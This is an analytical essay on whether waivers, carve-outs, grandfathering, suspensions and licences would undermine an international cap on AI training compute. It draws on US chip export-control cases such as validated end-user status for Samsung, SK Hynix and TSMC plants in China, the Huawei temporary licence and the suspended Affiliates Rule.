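# Waivers and Exemptions in International Agreements to Limit AI Computing

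## What an exemption is, and the argument that exemptions would undo a limit on AI training

An exemption is permission to do what a rule otherwise forbids. Treaties on trade and human rights commonly contain exemptions, and so do US regulations on computer chip exports. In recent years, researchers concerned that much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause a catastrophe have drafted agreements under which governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Such a cap would cost some companies a great deal of money, especially those that own chip plants and data centres they cannot move, and those companies would ask for exemptions. One objection to the cap is that these exemptions would undo it.

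### Compute, and why the drafts limit it

Engineers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Each such process is a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the term for both the large run that first produces a model and later runs that modify it. Their paper includes a full draft treaty that would halt AI development before anyone reaches superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

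Engineers measure the computing power, or compute, used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic that a chip performs. They measure a data centre's compute by counting its chips, and they convert different chip models into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia processor that performs 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under realistic but optimistic conditions, these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours and 10²⁵ in about twelve days.

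A training threshold is the number of operations above which an agreement forbids a training run or puts it under supervision. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals. In the four that name a figure, outright bans start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it. Their draft treaty instead limits the number of operations used in training. Operations are easier to define and count, and a company at the frontier needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips to perform enough of them. But better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, so after a little over two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations can produce a system that once took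 10²⁵. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research. Without that restriction, an exemption of fixed size would allow more capable systems every year.

Few companies make the chips. A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on silicon wafers with chipmaking tools: lithography machines that print the patterns, other machines that deposit and etch layers of material, and equipment for measuring, testing and packaging. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip or to halt production. It also means a handful of companies would bear much of the cost of a halt, and no government could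 easily replace them.

### Export controls and licences

Governments already restrict this supply chain through export controls, which are rules against selling or transferring listed goods and know-how to certain foreign buyers. According to Casey's report for the US Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), the most common aim is to keep goods from reaching particular foreign states, organisations or persons. Governments also use controls to stop certain actors from exporting and to signal disapproval of another country's conduct. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

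Export controls work better when allies adopt them together, because buyers cannot then turn to another supplier and no country's exporters lose sales to less restricted competitors. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist states through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls.

A licence is permission for a transaction that needs advance approval under the rule. A licensing rule is little more than a reporting duty if the regulator approves nearly every application, and it comes close to a ban if the regulator starts from a presumption of denial.

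### Five ways of letting a firm off

A waiver is an exemption that an authority grants by decision to a named party, usually for a set time. The classic model in trade law is Article XXV:5 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as published by the World Trade Organization (WTO). It lets member countries waive one country's obligation in "exceptional circumstances" by two-thirds of the votes cast, if that majority includes more than half of the members. Feichtner's *The Law and Politics of WTO Waivers* stresses that such a vote formally suspends the obligation, so the country may lawfully stop complying while the rule remains valid. Trade lawyers use the word more loosely, since some WTO waivers work as general exceptions and are in substance carve-outs.

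A carve-out is an exemption that the drafters write into the rule itself for a class of countries, products, quantities or uses, so nobody has to grant it case by case. In the US export regulations, BIS's *Part 740* contains carve-outs called "license exceptions", each of which authorises, on stated conditions, exports that would otherwise need a licence. Validated end-user (VEU) status lets a foreign buyer's site receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment. It falls between a carve-out and a waiver because the programme is general but BIS chooses which sites to approve.

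Grandfathering exempts what already existed when a rule took effect. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using AI models that predate their proposed treaty, partly because developers have already released many of them openly and inspectors could not recall them. Many investment treaties have a similar provision, under which investments made while the treaty was in force stay protected for ten, fifteen or twenty years after it ends.

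A suspension turns off a whole rule for everyone until a stated date. Legal scholars also use the word when a single state puts its own duties on hold, which is closer to a waiver that the state grants itself.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A firm from country A owns a data centre in country B with 10,000 H100-equivalents, chips worth roughly $300 million at the 2025 price. An agreement takes effect that forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The firm had planned a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy the site for about four months.

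| Exemption | How the firm escapes the limit | Who else benefits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The treaty's council votes to let this firm complete this run within eighteen months | Nobody | On the date in the decision, unless the council renews it |
| Carve-out | The treaty text leaves out data centres in a class of countries that includes B | Every owner in those countries, including firms that arrive later | When the parties amend the text |
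| Grandfathering | The treaty text leaves out data centres that were running before it took effect | Owners of other existing sites, but nobody who builds later | When the site closes, or when the parties amend the text |
| Suspension | The parties switch the limit off for a year | Everyone, including firms that had lost nothing | On the stated date, unless the parties extend it |
| Licence | The treaty allows larger runs with prior approval, and the regulator approves this one | Nobody, though any firm may apply | When the run finishes; the next run needs a new licence |

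The firm performs the same 10²⁶ operations in every row, but the consequences for everyone else differ a good deal. A carve-out for country B gives other companies a reason to move their chips there. Whether a grandfather clause covers the building or the chips inside it could matter more than its date. If it covers the building, the firm can replace its processors with newer ones and run far more compute under the same exemption. The suspension releases the most compute because it frees sites whose owners never asked for relief.

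### What does not count as an exemption

If the negotiators had set the threshold at 10²⁷, the firm would not have needed permission. A high threshold leaves an activity outside the rule for everyone, whereas an exemption lets someone do what the rule covers. Commentators at LawAI, a legal research institute, also distinguish the two, calling compute thresholds an excellent "initial filter" that lawmakers should combine with carve-outs and exemptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar threshold for monitoring, which would leave out data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. It warns that advances in distributed training may let operators combine small clusters into one big enough to matter.

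Parties can also raise a threshold later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls the trigger for such an increase a relaxation condition and notes that a large enough increase would effectively end the agreement.

Withdrawal ends a state's membership and all its duties under the agreement. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, calls this "exit" and contrasts it with "escape", in which a state temporarily departs from some obligations but remains a party and commits no breach. If country B left the agreement, the firm and everyone else in B could train whatever they liked once the notice period ran out. B would also lose the benefits of membership, which under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted include the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

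Cheating is a breach of the agreement, in which the firm carries out its run in secret or B chooses to ignore it. Helfer reports that some scholars regard non-compliance as another form of flexibility, a safety valve for treaties that are too demanding. Under a limit on training, however, cheating differs from an exemption in practice. A firm with an exemption has declared its data centre, so inspectors know where it is and can watch what it runs, while a cheat has to hide the site or falsify its records.

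The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Swaine (2013), in *IL/IR Symposium*, objects to calling temporary relief an "escape", since the word implies that the state does not intend to return. He adds that the usual typologies try to sort devices both by when a state seeks relief and by the legal consequences, and do neither cleanly. North Korea's case can be classed as either withdrawal or violation. It announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United States and others do not recognise the withdrawal and count its later conduct as a violation.

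### The argument in four premises

The argument that exemptions would defeat a limit on AI training runs as follows.

1. A limit strands assets that firms cannot move, so heavy losses fall on a few firms and on the states that host them.
2. Those losers can obtain exemptions.
3. Governments renew and widen exemptions once they have granted them.
4. The exemptions release enough compute to defeat the limit.

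If all four hold, exemptions are enough to ruin the agreement. A proponent who claims that exemptions would be the first cause of failure must also show that they would ruin it sooner than secret projects, withdrawals or countries that never joined.

The losses here are sunk investments, meaning money already spent on a plant, data centre or contract that the owner cannot recover by selling or moving it. A limit on training would not necessarily cause such losses at every AI data centre. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep their data centres and continue running existing models under supervision, but would lose the income they expected from larger training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours that approach because switching the chips off could be very costly. Owners of chip plants could fare much worse, because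 they might be unable to run their machines or sell them. The draft treaty halts AI chip production wherever inspectors cannot track it, and allows the sale of chipmaking tools only if the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees unanimously.

Finke expects companies with an economic stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing a limit, regardless of what the drafters intended. This prediction about their motives is plausible, but whether they succeed depends on who decides. A firm that needs only its own government's consent has an easier task than one that must also persuade a rival power.

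The treaties that Helfer reviews provide mixed evidence that exemptions grow. Members of the old trade regime invoked its main safeguard clause, which let a country temporarily raise barriers to protect a struggling industry, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Countries that used the clause were supposed to compensate those that lost trade, but compensation dwindled over the years until it played a trivial part. Human rights treaties let states suspend certain rights in an emergency. Governments that answer to strong courts and voters generally state how long the suspension will last, while those without such checks tend to renew theirs for several years in a row. Renewal seems to depend heavily on whether courts and voters can hold the government to account.

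The compute released by exemptions can be compared with the compute that might be hidden, to judge whether it would be enough to undo a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think that as thresholds fall, enforcement would first become intractable at undeclared facilities, though they consider only technical feasibility and concede that legal and commercial obstacles may limit enforcement sooner. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a further search. They cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre in the invented case is at the bottom of that range, so a few dozen exemptions of its size could release as much compute as the secret projects they worry about, although inspectors would know where all the exempted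 sites were.

### Where the evidence comes from

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists. Negotiators have struggled even with narrower subjects. UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July to create an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but creating it does not cap training runs. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and China, whose agreement matters most, as drifting apart. The evidence on exemptions therefore has to come from rules that governments have already operated, chiefly the US controls on chips, COCOM,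 and the treaties on warships and the ozone layer.

Chip controls are the closest of these in subject, but the analogy is imperfect. They serve mostly to deny goods to a rival, so a government that exempts a firm weakens its own pressure on that rival without breaking any promise to it. Under a limit that the parties accept for themselves, each exemption gives one party something the others have given up, so the others have reason both to resist it and to demand the same.

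## Validated end-user status for foreign-owned chip plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan own chip plants in China that run largely on American tools. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sending such tools to advanced chip plants in China, whoever owned them. The companies could not move their plants, and Washington gave them relief, first as a one-year authorisation, then as validated end-user (VEU) status with no end date, and since January 2026 as annual licences.

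### How the status works

BIS created VEU status in June 2007 through *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). Most of that rule tightened trade with China. It required exporters to get a licence for about twenty kinds of product, including lasers, aircraft engines and underwater systems, if they knew that the Chinese buyer meant them for military use. After receiving 57 comments from businesses and others, BIS had cut the number of affected categories from 47 to 31. VEU status, by contrast, eased trade. China had become a major market, and BIS wanted American firms to be able to sell to proven civilian customers there without asking permission each time.

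A candidate for the status submits a request to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. The committee judges the candidate on several criteria, including a record of purely civilian work. If the committee approves the request, BIS adds an entry to a public list in the export regulations. The entry gives the company's name, the date, the approved sites and the items that may go there, according to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025).

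From then on, an American maker of etching machines, for example, can ship a listed machine to the site without filing an application, waiting for an answer or risking a refusal. The permission also covers firms that re-export American goods from a third country or transfer them within China. In return, the owner of the site takes on duties. *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* (Hawkins and Lee, 2025) reports that the three chipmakers had to comply with security requirements and disclose certain information to the US government.

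Each entry covers particular sites, so a new plant elsewhere in China needs separate approval. The eligible items differ by company, and no entry may include goods that the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. The committee can also remove a company, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS may carry out the removal in a final rule without prior public notice or comment. A company therefore has no assurance that its status will last, even if its entry has no end date.

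### The plants that needed it

BIS had designed the programme around the buyer's trustworthiness. The October 2022 controls depended on a plant's location and what it could make, so they applied even to plants with a clean record of civilian use. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US government was concerned that China would use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop AI models with military uses. BIS restricted exports of the chips and of the equipment that plants in China could use to make their own.

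The equipment controls applied to plants making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND flash of 128 layers or more. DRAM and NAND flash are both memory chips. DRAM is the faster working memory that a computer uses while it runs. NAND flash keeps its data when the power is off, and manufacturers use it in phones, personal computers and the storage drives of data centres. They increase its density by stacking more layers of memory cells.

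The exemptions mattered far more to the South Korean firms than to TSMC, as shown by the shares in Evertiq's *Samsung, SK Hynix lose US waiver on chip gear for China use* (2025) and in Hawkins and Lee.

| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash | 35–40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, which bought it from Intel | NAND flash | About 20% of its NAND |
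| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic chips, 16 nanometres at the most advanced | About 3% of its total capacity |

TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the Chinese share of Samsung's NAND output in 2025 slightly lower, at 30 to 35%. By either estimate, Samsung could not have quickly replaced the output of its Xi'an plant. None of the owners could have run a plant without imports until the politics changed, because chip plants need regular foreign supplies, from spare parts to chemicals.

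None of the four plants makes the advanced processors used to train frontier AI models. Exempting the plants therefore weakened US controls less than exempting a large data centre would weaken an agreement to limit AI training.

### From one-year authorisations to annual licences

Within days of the October 2022 rule, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to keep bringing controlled equipment into their Chinese plants.

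In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the earlier time-limited authorizations with a broader one that had no end date. The two companies' Chinese subsidiaries were already on the validated end-user (VEU) list, so BIS only had to update the items they could receive (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The update took effect on 17 October, the same day BIS issued a second round of chip controls on China. *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Items Eligible for VEU Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that the eligible items included goods newly controlled in that round.

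In *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), BIS presented the change as a joint effort with South Korea to secure chip supply chains. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole'* reports that BIS had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruption to those chains.

BIS later described the status as covering "most" American goods, software and technology, but no plant in China could get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The lack of these machines hurt SK Hynix's DRAM plant most. SemiAnalysis' *2022 NAND Process Technology Comparison* explained that the company's newest generation of DRAM required them, so the plant would slowly fall behind and within a few years would make memory at a higher cost per unit than its sister plants abroad. SK Hynix had planned to avoid this problem by converting the plant to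 NAND flash, whose tools were not then controlled, but the October 2022 rule blocked that option for any company without an exemption.

TSMC received the same status for its Nanjing plant, but BIS never published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of regulations. The public learned of it from one of TSMC's annual reports. A count of exemptions based on the official list would therefore have missed TSMC's.

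On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was removing Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian plant from the list, effective 31 December. A few days later TSMC said that US officials had told it the same about its Nanjing plant. The owners had about four months to obtain licences. BIS estimated that removing the three listed entries would bring 1,000 extra licence applications a year, or nearly one a day for each entry. It estimated that each application would take 29.7 minutes to file, or 495 hours a year in all, which is trivial for companies of this size. The wait for a decision was a bigger worry, because BIS already had a large volume of requests to process, and a plant that lacks a part may have to idle a production line until the part arrives. People familiar with the matter told Hawkins and Lee that US officials were looking for ways to reduce the burden.

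At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Washington had granted Samsung and SK Hynix an annual licence to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026. The licence works as a renewable waiver, since it favours named companies and runs for a set time. It also lets the government control quantities. A US export licence normally states the goods, quantity and value it covers, while a validated end-user (VEU) entry lists items and leaves the quantity to the buyer. A company with an annual licence therefore has to forecast its needs and apply again if more machines break than it expected. The quantities in the 2026 licences are not public.

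BIS withdrew an exemption that it had granted without an end date, which counts against the premise that governments renew and widen exemptions once granted. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the South Korean firms had the replacement before the old status lapsed.

### Reasons and objections

BIS gave its reasons in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), arguing that the Biden administration had let a few foreign companies send most American technology to their Chinese plants without licences, while no US-owned plant had this privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that such loopholes put US companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

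"Loophole" is a strange word for a permission that a U.S. government committee granted under a rule published in 2007. BIS was right that no American-owned plant had the status in August 2025, but an American company, Intel, had once held it for the Dalian plant. The entry was still in Intel's name when BIS deleted it, although SK Hynix had bought the plant by then. BIS did not name any American plant that had lost business because of the exemption.

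The complaint about unequal treatment is still serious, and any exemption for named firms is open to it. BIS could have resolved it by offering American firms the same status, but that would have sent more controlled tools to China. Ending the status for all firms resolved it in a way that was consistent with the purpose of the controls.

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the United States of acting selfishly and using export controls as a tool. The ministry warned of serious harm to the stability of global chip supply chains and urged Washington to reverse the decision. It also promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese enterprises, which it did not specify.

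Taiwan's economy ministry reacted more mildly, saying that the revocation would make the Nanjing plant's operations less predictable but would not affect the competitiveness of Taiwan's chip industry, as one might expect given that the plant has 3% of TSMC's capacity.

South Korea had far more to lose, and VEU status had been a top priority for the chipmakers and for foreign officials. The commentator Lee (2026) gives the fullest statement of the South Korean grievance in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, arguing that Washington has two conflicting aims. It wants South Korean chipmakers to build plants in the United States, and it wants to keep chipmaking technology out of China, where the same companies have much of their production. The second aim burdens the firms whose money and cooperation the first requires. Lee grants that Beijing has its own interest in the dispute.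 The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

### Keeping a plant running and upgrading it

When BIS withdrew the status, it said that it intended to license what the companies needed to operate their existing plants, but not anything that would "expand capacity or upgrade technology". A replacement valve clearly keeps a plant running and a second factory building clearly expands it, but most of what a memory plant buys falls between these two cases.

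Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so the makers compete on cost per bit. SemiAnalysis points out that only the latest technology gives the lowest cost. A NAND plant that keeps making chips with the same number of layers while its rivals add more will lose money on each chip, and eventually its owner will have no reason to keep it open. A licence that covers only operation therefore preserves the plant for a year or two but leads to its gradual closure over ten years.

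The tools make maintenance even harder to distinguish from upgrades. Manufacturers form memory cells by etching deep, narrow holes through a stack of layers, and a taller stack needs a more capable etching machine. If an old machine wears out and its maker now sells only a better model, the replacement is both maintenance and an upgrade. An official reading the application cannot tell from the machine alone whether the company intends to maintain its production or upgrade it.

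A plant's "capacity" can mean the number of wafers it processes or the amount of storage it produces. Suppose a plant processes 100,000 silicon wafers a month, and its owner converts it from 128-layer to 236-layer memory chips without adding wafers. Its capacity in wafers stays the same, but if the storage on each wafer rises roughly in proportion to the layers, its capacity in bits grows by about 84%. Converting it to 286 layers would more than double the original capacity in bits.

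TrendForce, citing South Korean press reports, wrote in March 2026 that Samsung had finished phasing out 128-layer chips at its Xi'an plant and was mass-producing 236-layer ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), an account of a Reuters investigation, that Samsung's next step is to make 286-layer chips. Reuters' unnamed sources said that the company aimed to process 5,000 wafers a month at 286 layers by December 2026 and 40,000 a month one year later. Samsung replied that the work complied with US rules and that it was neither expanding capacity nor building new facilities. The claim about capacity may well be true if capacity is measured in wafers.

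SK Hynix is moving its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more. Reuters' sources said that it had permission for up to 240 and might ask to develop chips with more than 300 layers there. Both companies confirmed that they were upgrading in close consultation with Washington, but Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment US officials had licensed.

*삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026), a South Korean report on the same investigation, compared these plans with BIS's stated policy of refusing upgrades. Moving from 192 to 240 layers is an upgrade by any ordinary definition, so BIS has either relaxed its policy or interprets "upgrade" more loosely in private than in public. In November 2026, however, officials were reluctant to approve more tools for Dalian because the tools might add capacity or improve the technology.

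SK Hynix may have a ceiling on the number of layers in its chips, which is easier to enforce than a ban on upgrades. Anyone can buy a finished chip and have a laboratory count its layers, so officials do not have to guess what a machine is for. But a ceiling permits every improvement up to that number, and as competitors pass it, the plant's owner will ask for a higher one.

Uncertainty about the next licence gives companies another reason to upgrade early. TrendForce cited a South Korean newspaper's view that the prospect of tighter controls might prompt Samsung to speed up its work at Xi'an. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026) reported that the two companies invested 1.5 trillion won, about $1 billion, in their Chinese plants in 2025, the year Washington revoked their status. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) found that they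 were raising equipment spending there through 2027 even as their access to Western tools became less predictable. Demand for memory from AI data centres could explain much of this spending, so it is hard to say how much the deadlines added.

### What the plants passed on to Chinese industry

A foreign-owned plant could help China's chip industry if its engineers took their skills to Chinese employers, its machines ended up in Chinese hands, or its owner bought from Chinese suppliers and taught them what a leading manufacturer requires. Little public evidence exists on any of these effects, and most of it concerns suppliers and comes from one report.

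*Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (Reuters, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said both companies were evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for their Chinese plants. The companies wanted a backup supplier in case Washington restricted the servicing and replacement of Western tools already in place. The trials had not led to any decision on wider use. Samsung denied testing or considering testing AMEC equipment for its China factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

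Two of the report's sources said that the tests began about two years earlier, so around the middle of 2024. Both companies then held VEU status with no end date and could import most American tools freely. If the sources are right, the companies turned to a Chinese supplier because they doubted that the exemption would last, and that doubt helped Chinese industry more than the exemption itself did.

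When BIS announced the revocation, Patrick, in *US tightens rules for Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix chip production in China*, raised the similar possibility that it might help Chinese manufacturers. Any effect on Chinese toolmakers so far must be small compared with the business they get from Chinese chipmakers. AMEC already supplies Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main producer of NAND flash. According to the sources, this record helped persuade Samsung and SK Hynix that some of AMEC's machines were ready for testing. Deutsche Bank expects AMEC and three other Chinese toolmakers to capture 25 to 30% of a $28 billion domestic market in 2026.

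YMTC is also the plants' direct competitor. According to the research firm Omdia, its share of China's NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. Reuters attributed the shift partly to American restrictions, which had limited the two companies' ability to modernise their plants. But together they lost 5.5 percentage points, while YMTC gained 10.5. Nearly half of YMTC's gain therefore came from other suppliers, and the obstacles to upgrading at Xi'an and Dalian cannot explain that part.

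The same figures do not rule out that YMTC learned from its foreign neighbours. But it already makes small volumes of 294-layer chips, more layers than Samsung plans for Xi'an. Layer counts are a crude measure of technology, but they provide no evidence that YMTC relies on the exempted plants to advance.

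## Time-limited waivers and how often they are renewed

The one-year authorisations for Samsung and SK Hynix became open-ended, which fits the third premise of the argument against exemptions, that governments renew and widen exemptions once they have granted them. Two other American exemptions are a better test of this premise because each had a published end date, and BIS had to decide what to do when it arrived. One let companies keep dealing with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, after the US government blacklisted it. The other suspended a rule that extended US export controls to affiliates of listed companies.

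### The parts of a time limit

A time-limited exemption has an end date, a test for renewal and a default. The test is the condition the holder must meet to get more time, such as showing that it looked for a substitute and found none. Without a test, officials may renew the exemption for any reason, even one unrelated to why they granted it. The default is what happens if nobody decides by the end date.

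Whether a waiver lapses or continues by default can matter more than when it comes up for renewal. Suppose a firm needs a waiver from a treaty's council to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions. If the waiver lapses unless the council renews it, either country can end it by blocking renewal, whereas if it continues until the council revokes it, either can preserve it by blocking revocation.

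Both American exemptions had the stricter default, under which permission lapses unless there is a new decision to extend it. Neither had a written test for renewal.

### The Huawei licence

On 16 May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with listed American goods without a licence. In Huawei's case the restriction covered all goods under US export rules, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Phone companies that already ran Huawei equipment, some of them in rural America, risked losing the parts and software that kept their networks going. Four days later BIS issued the Temporary General License, which worked as a waiver for dealings with Huawei and was due to end on 19 August. Any exporter could use it without applying.

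The licence covered the upkeep of existing networks, support for existing phones, cybersecurity research, and work with Huawei on technical standards for 5G mobile networks. BIS tightened these terms when it first extended the licence, in its *Temporary General License* (2019). It deleted the provision on standards, saying that existing regulations already covered them. It specified that network upkeep did not include general-purpose computers or chipmaking equipment, and it allowed software updates only if they did not enhance the original product's capabilities. Exporters also had to obtain a signed statement from Huawei about how it would use the goods. The same rule brought 46 more Huawei affiliates under the licence, but only because BIS was adding them to the Entity List at the same time.

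BIS extended the licence five times.

| Extension | New end date | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 18 November 2019 | 91 |
| November 2019 | 16 February 2020 | 90 |
| February 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 45 |
| March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 44 |
| May 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 90 |

BIS issued the permission for three months but extended it five times, so it lasted almost fifteen months.

In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether to keep extending the licence. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (BIS, 2020) summarises the 25 replies. All thirteen companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep the licence. Many asked for longer extensions, of three to eighteen months, or for a permanent licence that BIS could revoke at any time. The other twelve replies came from individuals and anonymous writers, who were highly critical and wanted BIS to end the licence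 immediately. The firms with money at stake were unanimous, as one would expect from the argument against exemptions, but they did not get most of what they asked for.

BIS agreed with the firms that repeated short extensions burdened both industry and government, but it drew the opposite conclusion. It had meant the licence to give companies time to find other suppliers and had never intended all of its provisions to be permanent. When it announced the last extension in May, the Commerce Department told users to work out how losing the licence would affect them and be ready to apply for individual licences, according to AJOT's *DOC issues expected final 90 day extension of temporary general license*. The licence expired on 13 August 2020. BIS let the provisions on networks and phones lapse but turned the one on cybersecurity research into a permanent carve-out, after commenters warned that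 unpatched Huawei phones would expose their users and the networks around them to attack.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The second case began when BIS tightened its restrictions. Until September 2025, the restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not apply to a legally distinct foreign subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS worried that listed companies could buy through new firms they created abroad. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed companies together hold at least 50%. If one listed company owns 30% of a foreign supplier and another owns 25%, the rule covers the supplier even though neither company controls it alone.

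The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 with a temporary general licence due to expire on 28 November. BIS suspended the whole rule from 10 November, after six weeks in force. It returned to the older standard without withdrawing its September judgement that this standard did not adequately protect national security.

The decision to suspend the BIS Affiliates Rule came from above BIS. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced it in a television interview on 30 October, before BIS had acted, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Was it bird was it plane*. The suspension followed talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Dibble's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended for One Year* explains that the US granted it in exchange for China suspending its licensing regime for rare earths, a group of metals that makers of cars and chips need.

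A single affiliate would have had a harder time getting relief. The committee that manages the Entity List adds companies by majority vote, but its member departments must agree unanimously to remove or modify an entry. Relief for all affiliates at once did not require such a vote.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule and wrote its return into the regulations in advance, so that the rule would come back into force on 10 November 2026 without further action. The law firm Skadden pointed this out to clients, and Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, urged companies to use the year to find out who owned their customers and to reduce their exposure.

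On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension of its rule expanding end-user controls was due to end, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and, as export control law allows, did not consider the public comments on the original rule. If nothing changes before then, the rule will have been suspended for fourteen months after six weeks in force.

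### China's matching suspensions

China extended its own pause in the same month. In October 2025 it had expanded its controls to more rare earths, certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, and it then paused the new measures for a year after the two leaders met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 the Ministry of Commerce extended the pause to 10 January, when the American one also ends, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

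On the same day the ministry also suspended for two more months its April 2025 ban on supplying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters must still apply to the ministry before they supply any of the 16. The suspension therefore replaces the ban with a licensing requirement, and the ministry can refuse any sale.

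The last extension covers gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, several of which chipmakers use. China had banned their export to the United States in principle, which hurt American industry, and then suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January 2027, seventeen days after the American suspension ends. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force throughout. Beijing considered that ban a matter of security.

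### How an end date leads to renewal

A firm that expects its waiver to be renewed keeps spending on whatever the waiver allows. It then has more to lose when the waiver next expires, so officials who were reluctant to refuse renewal the first time become even more reluctant.

Suppose that the $300 million of chips in the invented data centre lose a fifth of their original value each year and would be useless to the firm without a waiver, which the council renews annually. The loss the firm would suffer from a refusal shrinks every year if it buys no more chips, but grows if it spends another $200 million on chips at the start of each year.

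| End of year | Loss if the firm buys no more chips | Loss if it buys $200 million of chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 million | $400 million |
| 2 | $180 million | $460 million |
| 3 | $120 million | $480 million |

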